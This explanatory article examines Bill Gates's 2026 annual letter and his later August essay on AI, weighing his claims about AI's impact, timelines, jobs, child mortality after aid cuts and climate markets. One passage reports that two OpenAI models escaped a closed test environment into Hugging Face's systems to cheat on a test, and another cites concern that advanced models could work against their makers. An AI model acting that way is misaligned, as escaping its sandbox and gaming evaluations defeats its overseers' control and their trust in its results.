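# Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter "Optimism with Footnotes" and its arguments about AI

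## What the letter says and who wrote it

"The Year Ahead: Optimism with Footnotes" is the 2026 annual letter of Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works chiefly on health, farming and education. Gates posted the letter on his website, Gates Notes, on 9 January 2026, according to QOSHE's *Bill Gates’ Optimism Comes With ‘Footnotes’ After a Tough Year* (2026), and Fortune printed the whole text the same morning in Pringle's *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (2026). The letter is about 2,000 words long and mostly covers foreign aid, health and climate change. Fewer than 500 words are about the disruptions that artificial intelligence may cause. On 26 August Gates returned to AI in an essay of nearly 6,000 words, "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." He was much gloomier by then and made proposals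 that are not in the letter.

### The argument in order

Gates writes that he is still an optimist "because I see what innovation accelerated by artificial intelligence will bring". He cites HIV treatment as evidence that innovation deserves this trust. An HIV diagnosis used to be a death sentence, but with today's treatment a patient can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. He says budget cuts kept the drugs from people in 2025, but "breakthroughs are a bell that cannot be unrung." On this view, knowledge survives funding cuts, so each recovery starts from a higher point than the last. Gates expects five difficult years and then, within the decade, "a new era of unprecedented progress".

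The HIV example supports the idea that knowledge lasts, but not the idea that AI will speed up discovery, since researchers developed the main HIV treatments long before today's AI existed. Gates assumes that AI will have this effect.

The "footnotes" are three questions that he says will determine the course of progress. The first is whether a world that is getting richer will give more to those in need, after a year in which rich countries cut aid and deaths of young children rose. The second is whether the world will scale up innovations that improve equality in climate, health care and education, where he thinks market incentives fall short. He presents AI as a help here, through better advice for poor farmers, medical guidance for every patient and lessons fitted to each pupil. The third is whether people will keep the disruption AI causes small. AI is therefore both the reason for his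 optimism and one of the things that could spoil it.

Gates opens his discussion of the disruptions by claiming that AI will change society more than anything else humans have created. He then warns readers not to take comfort from missed deadlines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of cognitive work. He believes progress will not level off before machines exceed human abilities. He names the use of AI by bad actors and its disruption of the job market as two big challenges for the next decade.

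Gates says very little about bad actors. He recalls a 2015 talk in which he warned that the world was unready for a pandemic, then writes one sentence about the new danger, that a non-government group will use "open source AI tools" to design a biological weapon. The more exact term for such tools is open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on their own servers, where they can block a request or close an account. They couldn't do either if a copy were running on someone else's computer, which is why the worry is about open models in particular.

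The letter gives more space to jobs. Gates says AI will let people produce far more with less labour, so "in a mathematical sense" society should be able to arrange for everyone to gain. He admits that the effects are hard to model, since cheaper output can raise demand, as it did in computing, where falling costs made the whole market grow. Still, he thinks AI is improving fast enough that it is already disrupting demand for software developers, and that warehouse work and phone support will follow. He wants people to use 2026 to prepare.

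Gates writes confidently but gives reasons for only some of his claims. He explains why he thinks markets alone will not deliver clean technology (without a large carbon tax, nobody has enough incentive to build it) and why he is uncertain about jobs. But he offers no source or supporting figure for his claims that AI will change society the most, that its intelligence has no upper limit, that AI-assisted bioterrorism is a greater risk than a natural pandemic, and that AI makes software developers at least twice as efficient. He gives half a sentence each to a shorter working week and to areas of life without AI. On policy, he says that people must be deliberate about how they develop, govern and deploy AI, and that political parties will probably differ.

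Gates writes that machines will surpass people and that their abilities have no upper limit, but he does not discuss whether people could still direct or stop them. He gives no date for when machines will surpass people, so he may have thought it lay outside the decade he was discussing. In August he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he used to regard losing control of AI as a problem for "many years from now", which fits this reading.

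Gates starts from innovation but finishes by resting his hope on people's ability to foresee and prepare for problems and their capacity to care about others. The shift makes sense because his three questions concern what people choose to do with inventions, and no invention can settle that. But he has just described a recent failure of each ability. His example of foresight is a warning about pandemics that the world did not act on before Covid, and his evidence on care is a year in which rich countries gave less and more children died. He says the coming years can bring progress "as long as we keep exercising those abilities", but the letter contains little evidence that people are doing so.

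### What the press took from it

Many of the headlines came from one 26-word sentence on bioterrorism. Fortune ran *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) within an hour of publishing the letter, and NDTV in India ran a similar story, *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be Used To Develop Bioterrorism Weapons*. GeekWire called bioterrorism Gates's "top AI concern", though its article opened with his call to prepare and his claim that AI has no upper limit. In *Bill Gates*, written for the trade site eWeek, Shein (2026) highlighted bad actors and the job market.

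Other reports matched the letter's own balance of topics more closely. A second Fortune story (2026) focused on aid cuts and children's deaths, and Business Today's *Optimism with caveats* (2026) emphasized the appeal to rich countries and rich individuals to give more.

The reporters summarised Gates's letter and mostly did not test his claims, perhaps because it has so few proposals to dispute. Open disagreement came with the August essay, when an expert questioned his remedies in ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026).

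### From 2023 to August 2026

In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that he had been meeting with the team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, an American test at the level of a first college course, on questions for which it had no specific training. He expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert who scored the whole test gave it the top grade. Gates called this the most important advance since the graphical user interface. Yet he judged the danger of AIs running out of control "no more urgent today than it was before", and thought that a very powerful AGI might be a decade or a century away.

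In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published in July 2023, Gates argued that the best reason for confidence was that "we have done it before". People had responded to the dangers of cars with speed limits and seat belts, and he thought they could do something similar with AI, partly by using AI itself. He compared AI's effect on work to the arrival of the personal computer and did not expect it to be as dramatic as the Industrial Revolution. He opposed a temporary halt to AI development, arguing that criminals would not observe it. He deliberately left out the question of an AI with goals of its own.

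By January 2026, Gates had become less confident in historical precedent. He wrote in the letter that AI would bring challenges "very different from past innovations", but he still used the history of computing to suggest that making software cheaper might increase demand for it.

In August he gave up the precedent, arguing that the move from farms to offices took generations and created jobs that needed human thinking, whereas AI may replace the thinking. This argument appears in the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). He now saw AI as either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". That line appears at the top of the essay on Gates Notes, where it is also titled *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). To the letter's two challenges he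 added a third, that AI companions could stunt children's development and displace human relationships. He also proposed new national and international institutions, a tax on AI tokens and robots, and a class of work reserved for people.

He went further in interviews. "I don't like saying that innovation may be a net negative," he told The New York Times, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said the chance of a net negative outcome "on the current course and speed" was very high. Axios also quotes the essay, where he says he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI down globally, though he does not expect one. His position has changed a lot since 2023 but has not quite reversed, because his objection then was that bad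 actors would carry on during a halt, and a plan that failed to bind them would hardly be credible.

Gates gave several reasons for the change. The technology had exceeded his expectations. He said three advances had stunned him in his life: the graphical interface in 1980, OpenAI's demonstration in 2022, and this year the progress of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he considers better than himself "in a meaningful sense". He also said the industry was passing points at which it had once promised to stop and think. He listed them for GeekWire as easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, machines on which people depend emotionally, mass job losses and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He added that executives didn't voice their private worries publicly because they had money to raise.

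Programming is the subject Gates knows best, so his surprise is some evidence, but it is one man's judgement of one skill. The thresholds are a stronger reason because other people can check them. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, notes that Gates cites no specific example of AI's advances in the essay, and she supplies one. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to cheat on the test. This bears directly on the danger Gates had left out in January. On loss of control, he relied on specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, whom he had heard say on a podcast that advanced models could end up working against their makers.

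Gates kept much of his January argument, but he changed his mind about the technology's speed and about whether anyone was preparing for it. He still expected AI to help with medicine, schooling and farming, and he told GeekWire that it would do more good than harm in the poorest countries, with job losses reaching rich countries first. His "net negative" judgment, like his earlier optimism, depends on how people respond. He had been hopeful in January provided that people used their foresight, but in August he wrote that he saw no evidence of leaders, experts or communities confronting the challenges adequately.

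### Interests and standing

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still personally owns about 103 million shares in the company, according to JBizNews' *Bill Gates’ Foundation Closes Microsoft Chapter, Offloads Last $3.2 Billion Stake*. They would be worth some $43 billion at the share price in that report. The foundation's trust sold its last Microsoft shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026).

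The foundation also works with the companies whose products he discusses. Twelve days after the letter, it announced a $50 million programme with OpenAI for health care in Africa (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*). A four-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic followed in May, which includes grants, technical support and credits for using its Claude models (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic*).

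The letter does not mention any of these interests. In the August essay, Gates acknowledged deep financial ties to the technology industry and said his investment profits would go to the foundation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026). These ties give readers more reason to discount his hopes for AI than his fears, since a large Microsoft shareholder gains little by calling for taxes on AI use. His worry about open models may be an exception, because rules against them would help companies that sell access to closed ones. But the monitoring he proposed in August would cover commercial models as well as free ones.

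His reputation suffered in the same months. After emails of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were released early in 2026, Gates pulled out of an AI conference in February and answered a House committee's questions for nearly six hours in June. GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. In July, a review for the foundation by the law firm WilmerHale found that Gates and the foundation had held roughly 30 meetings with Epstein despite employees' concerns (Fortune China, 2026). The review found no evidence of payments to Epstein or of criminal activity (Tolomia, 2026, *Gates Foundation's Epstein review found no evidence of payments or criminal activity*).

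None of this affects the claims that outsiders can test, such as those about what open models can do or what is happening to employment. It matters more for claims that rest only on Gates's word, such as his report that nearly every AI leader he knows is privately worried.

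## The claim that AI will change society most and has no ceiling

Gates says that AI will change society more than anything else humans have created. He also says that there is no upper limit on how intelligent AI or how skilled robots can become, that progress will pass human level before it levels off, and that missed deadlines for AGI are no reason to think it will never come. The claim that there is no upper limit is the boldest of these, and his argument would be just as strong without it.

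### Ranking AI against earlier inventions

Gates does not say how he measures change across "all the things humans have ever created", which include farming, writing and money. Nobody has a scale for comparing all of those with AI. He made a more modest claim in 2023, when he called AI as fundamental as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, according to PC Gamer's *Bill Gates says the AI revolution is as fundamental*.

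Economists compare AI more narrowly, with general-purpose technologies, which keep raising productivity across the economy for many years. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three features of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and its core technology keeps improving. They think AI has all three, which puts it in the same class as electricity and the computer. Its rank within that class depends on how many kinds of work it reaches, how fast it spreads and how much it adds to output.

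Inventors had the dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electricity, according to research by the economic historian Paul David that DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work.

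Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Frey (2026) writes in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that output per hour in the United States finally surged by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but that the surge did not last. Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes a "J-curve" in which measured productivity dips before it climbs, because firms first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising, which official figures do not record as output.

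The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. Acemoglu estimates that tasks AI could affect make up 20% of GDP and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He also estimates that AI will cut the labour cost of the automated tasks by 27%, and that labour accounts for 53.5% of their value. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and 53.5% gives a rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade.

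Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published their estimate in 2024. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published three scenarios that run to 2030. They give the cost saving as a logarithm, so 0.30 means that costs fall by about 26%, and 0.80 means that they fall by about 55%.

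| Estimate | Share of GDP exposed | Share of that automated | Cost saving | Labour share | Productivity gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 0.51 |
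| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 2.10 |

Aghion and Bunel don't dispute Acemoglu's reasoning, but their estimate is ten times his because they think AI reaches three times as much of the economy and that more of it is worth automating. The computer boom added about one and a half percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Only the extreme scenario for AI exceeds that, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ slightly.

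Acemoglu's view has barely changed. In June 2026 he estimated that AI would automate about 5% of tasks over a decade, raising productivity by about 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). By October he had "no doubt" that current models had impressive capabilities, but he suspected that the laboratories were building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (posts collected in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

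Acemoglu's estimate only partly rebuts Gates. The formula counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, but it leaves out faster science. It also leaves out tasks that nobody could do before, which Acemoglu considers the more promising route. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near. Gates thinks machines will pass human level. So they disagree mostly about the technology, which growth accounting can't settle.

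Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much more of Gates's view of the technology but still expect the economy to lag behind it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offer 4% to 5% as a better baseline, which would still be enormous for a rich country.

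The productivity data so far are inconclusive. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity, and they think the recent American pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Imas reads the revised data differently. He cites the economist Jason Furman, who calculates that productivity grew 2.8% over the latest year and now accepts that AI contributed.

Productivity is also a poor measure of social change. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025), information technology raised productivity faster and further than steam did in its early years, but few people would conclude that the computer changed society more than the Industrial Revolution did. AI could raise productivity less than Acemoglu's critics expect and still transform schools, warfare and friendship. Gates's ranking may prove right, but for now it is a guess about the distant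 future.

### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity did

How fast AI changes society matters more to Gates's argument than whether it changes society most, because he wants people to spend 2026 preparing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the main case for a slow pace in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect the transformation to take decades. They separate inventing new AI methods from making products, deciding to use them, and the slower work of rebuilding jobs, firms and laws around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a better model speeds up invention but does little to speed up the rebuilding.

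Gates replied in August that AI can skip much of this. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era* summarises his argument that AI runs on devices and networks people already have and takes instructions in ordinary language, so users need no special training. Gates also expects competition to speed up adoption. Once one firm uses AI to cut its prices, rivals have to follow, and if established firms refuse, start-ups will do it instead.

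Narayanan and Kapoor had answered the point about devices a year earlier in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access probably speeds diffusion slightly. Narayanan makes the same point in his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, citing an earlier survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

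AI use has grown a great deal since then, but it is still limited. Carollo and colleagues see adoption rising quickly among American consumers and firms, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In a Danish study that Imas describes, 93% of workers whose employers supplied chatbots and training had used AI at work, but only 28% used it daily. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and called adoption "widespread but shallow".

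Narayanan and Kapoor blame institutions for the gap. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls this sort of explanation "cope" and blames the models instead. It argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once and that a true AGI could do whatever they do, so if firms are slow to adopt AI, it must still lack something that human workers have.

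The immigrant comparison is clever but incomplete. Immigrants can sign contracts, hold licences and answer to a court, which AI can't, and even so a foreign doctor may spend years requalifying. Still, if weak models are the main obstacle, better ones will remove it quickly and Gates's urgency makes sense. The adoption figures fit both explanations, because surveys don't distinguish firms that are waiting for reliable AI from firms that can't reorganise.

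The two camps are closer on the eventual size of the change than their slogans suggest. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) places AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

### "No upper limit"

The claim that AI has no ceiling is almost certainly false if taken literally. Computation uses energy and gives off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a machine cannot keep growing without eventually slowing down. Robots are also limited by the strength of their materials and the energy their batteries can hold.

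These limits are too distant to affect Gates's argument, since today's chips use many thousands of times more energy than Landauer's minimum. Money is a more immediate constraint. Carollo and colleagues note that developers may need tens of thousands of linked processors to train one leading model, though they also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year.

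Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a different kind of ceiling, set by the task. Computers are far better than people at chess because enormous amounts of calculation improve play. That much calculation may not help in forecasting an election, because much of the outcome can't be predicted from any information available beforehand, and a well-trained team may already be close to the best possible score. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

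The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting skill. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human skill depends more on tools than on biology, and that better tools, including AI, can also raise people's forecasting scores.

Gates doesn't need to win this dispute, because his argument requires only that AI progress continue past human level. A machine slightly better than people at most jobs, and much cheaper, would disrupt the labour market as much as one with unlimited intelligence.

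### Whether progress will level off first

One argument for Gates's view relies on the human brain instead of benchmarks. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible in a small object that uses little power, and there is no reason to assume that evolution produced the best possible design. But this doesn't show that current methods will reach human-level intelligence.

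The evidence from 2026 shows no sign of a plateau. Carollo and colleagues report that models are steadily getting cheaper and more capable, and by some measures are improving faster than before. Part of their evidence comes from METR, an organisation that grades software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. New models keep completing tasks that would take an expert longer.

AI advanced just as fast in mathematics, where it can already solve some problems that almost no person can. In 2025 AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but all of them failed the hardest problem. In July 2026 several systems got full marks, and by then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records. OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium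 Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues cite this result as an example of AI speeding up research.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between tasks that can be checked automatically and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Imas describes a study by Zora Wang and colleagues (2025) that matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to real occupations. It found that computing and mathematical jobs dominate the benchmarks but make up only 7.6% of American employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, gets 1.4% of the coverage, and legal work gets 0.3%. Rapid progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well AI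 can do most jobs.

The other gap is reliability, because small error rates compound over long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish a 20-step task correctly only about 54% of the time.

In August, Gates wrote that the biggest change for workers will come when AI can do a job with virtually no errors, since firms will then have every reason to run it without supervision. That may take a while. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Its writers found plenty to agree on with Narayanan and Kapoor in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, both sides expected AI to saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but, because of rare errors, to remain unfit for uses that demand high assurance until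 at least 2029. Their agreement is worth taking seriously because they disagree about nearly everything further out.

The case for robots is weaker. Gates admits they trail AI, but he thinks Americans underestimate them because much of the best work happens in China and because videos of clumsy dancing robots mislead people. He expects robots to start competing for some jobs in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. *Lab vs. Life* explains why that timeline could be optimistic. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took some twenty years because they have to learn on real roads, where experience comes slowly and mistakes can kill people.

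Self-driving cars also show, for one physical skill, that slow early progress need not end in a plateau. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now describe them as safer than human drivers and complain about public resistance to them, which is part of what limits their use.

### What missed deadlines prove

Gates is right that a missed deadline does not show that AGI will never come, since the forecast may be wrong only about the date. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop either, so he has few serious opponents on this narrow point.

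But missed deadlines should still lower our trust in the people and methods behind the predictions, and each one makes a very early arrival a little less likely. Some forecasts have also been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee, revisits forecasts made in mid-January for the whole of 2026. A month later, the ones about software engineering already looked much too cautious. Gates made the same mistake in 2022, when he thought OpenAI would need two or three years to pass a biology exam and it needed a few months.

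80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful each month while expectations swung up and down. The organisation's later *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between AI's performance on clean tests and on messy real work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

Gates gives no date for AGI, so he avoids the forecasters' embarrassment, but his prediction also can't be proved wrong. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know whether he expects AGI in five years or fifty. His August forecast about robots in construction and hospitality is more useful because anyone can check it in 2030.

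## Child deaths, aid cuts and the limits of markets

Gates expects AI to do a lot of good in places that can't pay for it. A health worker may use an app to diagnose malaria in a feverish child, but somebody still has to buy the drug to treat it. The first two of his three "footnotes", on generosity and on the limits of markets, are about who will pay.

### The rise in child deaths

Gates says he is most upset that the world "went backwards" in 2025. In Pringle's copy of the letter, Gates writes that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025. He calls this the first increase this century, after 25 years in which those deaths fell faster than ever before.

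His figures match those in the Gates Foundation's *2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025), published a month before the letter as part of an annual series on progress towards the UN's development goals. The foundation got them from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington that it has funded since 2007.

The 4.6 million figure is an estimate. Many poor countries do not register every birth and death, so IHME feeds the records that exist, along with surveys and censuses, into a statistical model. The 4.8 million figure is a projection based on the funding cuts IHME knew of by 17 October 2025, more than ten weeks before the end of the year, according to the Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025). In December the foundation wrote that child deaths "will increase" in 2025. In January Gates wrote that they "went up", although the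 deaths had still not been counted.

UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) estimates that there were 4.9 million child deaths in 2024, which is higher than Gates's number for 2025.

| Figure | Who produced it | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 million deaths in 2024 | IHME | Estimate |
| 4.9 million deaths in 2024 | UN IGME | Estimate |
| 4.8 million deaths in 2025 | IHME | Projection from announced aid cuts |
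| 27.3 million deaths from 2025 to 2030 | UN IGME | Projection at the current rate of decline |
| 12.5 million extra deaths by 2045 | IHME | Scenario: health aid 20% below 2024 |
| 16.3 million extra deaths by 2045 | IHME | Scenario: health aid 30% below 2024 |

The two expert groups use different methods, so the UN's estimate of 4.9 million doesn't prove Gates wrong. Still, it is hard to be confident that deaths rose by 200,000 when the groups' estimates for the year before differ by 300,000. The UN's figure of 27.3 million deaths over six years averages about 4.55 million a year, which implies that deaths keep falling. But that figure extends the recent trend, so it can't show whether the aid cuts broke that trend.

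Better evidence will take time. The WHO (2026) published new global health estimates in October, but they stop at 2023. The UN published its estimate for 2024 in March 2026, so its estimate for 2025 will probably appear in 2027. Gates presented a forecast as a fact, although he may turn out to be right.

### The forecast of 12 million deaths

Gates also writes that 12 million more children could die by 2045 if funding for health falls by 20%. Fortune linked this to the Goalkeepers report, which puts the figure at 12.5 million. The 20% cut applies to development assistance for health, which is money from outside donors, rather than to all health spending.

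In the first of two stages, IHME forecast each country's health spending up to 2045, once using trends from before 2025 and once with aid 20% below its 2024 level. For the lower-aid forecast, it assumed that governments would respond to the funding gap as they do on average.

It then used a method called stochastic frontier analysis to estimate child deaths from each country's spending. The "frontier" is the best result, such as the lowest rate of child deaths, that the data suggest a country could achieve for a given amount of money. Most countries fall short of it, and the gap shows how efficiently they use their money. IHME assumed that each country's efficiency would stay the same, so in its estimates lower spending leads to more child deaths. The extra deaths across all countries total 12.5 million, or roughly 600,000 a year.

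The assumption about efficiency could be wrong in either direction. A government that loses aid might cut waste and protect its vaccine programs, and then fewer children would die than IHME expects. But a sudden cut can also do harm out of proportion to the money lost, because a clinic that loses its only nurse can't use the medicines it still has. The method may also overstate how many lives health spending saves, because countries that spend more on health often have cleaner water and better schools, which save lives too.

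The 12.5 million deaths are in addition to those IHME would otherwise have expected. Gates blurs the difference between these additional deaths and a rising yearly total when he writes that the rising trend "will continue" unless aid recovers. The foundation's later projections seem milder. Parrou and Kraus (2026) report in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* that the September 2026 Goalkeepers figures, which take deep aid cuts into account, show child mortality still declining, though barely. A slow decline up to 2030 could include a rise in deaths in 2025, but not a rise every year.

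Gates was probably too hopeful about the size of the cuts. Health aid had already fallen by just under 27% in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *Child deaths will rise this year as aid cuts reverse progress*, so his 20% scenario assumes that some of the money comes back. *A Child's Fifth Birthday Should Not Depend On a Foreign Budget* (Menson, 2026) cites a projection by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that health aid could fall by 29% to 46%, or $5 billion to $8 billion, between 2024 and 2026. IHME and the OECD measure health aid differently, but on either measure IHME's 30% scenario, with 16.3 million deaths, now looks more realistic than the one Gates chose.

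### Whether aid cuts caused the rise

Gates writes that reduced support from rich countries drove the increase in deaths. IHME's projection can't serve as evidence for this, because the aid cuts were one of its inputs. The model estimates what the cuts would do if past relationships between money and deaths still held. Gates was more careful in December, when BusinessWorld reported that he called the cuts a key reason and also mentioned poor countries' growing debts.

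There are good reasons to think the cuts did serious damage. Stephen Lim of IHME estimated that some countries spent 20% less on health because of them (Michigan Public, 2025). He also said in a briefing that low-income countries cannot easily replace the money, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Child deaths under 5 believed to be rising for first time*. The same article mentions a separate study in *The Lancet*, which found that the dismantling of USAID, the American aid agency, could lead to 14 million extra deaths over five years, including adults as well as children. A different team did that study, but they also projected from past experience, so it makes Gates's explanation more plausible without confirming that the deaths happened.

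Other evidence complicates Gates's account. Parrou and Kraus note that progress slowed sharply around 2015, a decade before these cuts. War and weak government also matter a great deal. According to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026), fragile and conflict-affected countries have a quarter of the world's births but half of its deaths among children under five.

Vaccination seems to have held up better than talk of a reversal suggests. Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts*, published in July 2026, describes WHO and UNICEF estimates that show coverage improving, particularly in lower-income countries. In November, Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries* put global measles deaths at a historic low. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, has an obvious interest in good news about vaccines, but a general collapse of health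 services should have shown up in these figures. A partial collapse might not have, because donors often fund vaccines through separate multi-year pledges, so a country can keep vaccinating children while its malaria or feeding programmes run out of money.

Cuts this large almost certainly caused child deaths, but the data can't yet show whether they caused enough to reverse the global trend in a single year.

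### Who should pay

Gates bases his appeal for generosity on the golden rule, which he applies to governments and the wealthy. He expects philanthropy to grow quickly, with a record number of billionaires in the world. He also argues that aid is cheap, costing even the most generous countries less than 1% of GDP.

In the *2026 Gates Foundation Annual Letter*, Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, wrote that wealthy countries had withdrawn tens of billions of dollars from health and development. Philanthropy is too small to make up for that. In September the foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, according to Pollard's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That is $500 million a year for AI across health, education and farming, while the OECD's lowest estimate of the fall in health aid alone is $5 billion. Suzman called the pledge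 a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products.

Menson draws a different lesson from the cuts, asking how Africans allowed a budget decision made thousands of miles away to have so much power over whether their children live. African leaders promised in 2001 to spend 15% of their budgets on health, but Parrou and Kraus put the actual share at around 6%. They cite Rwanda as an example of what a determined government can do. It trained 58,000 community health workers, four for every village, and since 2000 its child mortality has fallen from 184 deaths per 1,000 births to 38.

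The letter leaves a gap by not discussing how much poor countries should spend on their own health services. Domestic spending doesn't make aid unnecessary, though. Rwanda had a lot of foreign help, and 15% of a very small budget still buys very little health care.

### Why markets underfund clean technology

Climate change is Gates's clearest example of a market falling short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tonne of ordinary cement costs $100 and does $80 of damage to the climate, while clean cement costs $150 and does none. Clean cement is cheaper for the world, because ordinary cement costs $180 once the damage is counted. But the builder buys ordinary cement, because it costs him only $100 and the damage falls on other people. This gives inventors little reason to spend ten years on clean cement, and investors little reason to fund the work.

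A carbon tax of $80 a tonne of cement would fix this by making the builder pay for the damage. Gates thinks a large global carbon tax is politically unachievable. He proposes instead to get the price of clean cement below $100, so that builders choose it without a tax.

A second problem is scale. New products are expensive at first and get cheaper as factories make more of them. The first customers pay for improvements that later customers enjoy, so everyone would rather wait. That is why Gates says government policy in rich countries is still critical, and why he founded Breakthrough Energy, which funds clean technology. Bloomberg Government's *Gates Warns ‘Market Forces’ Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026) noted that the letter came out just as President Trump was pulling the United States out of major climate organisations.

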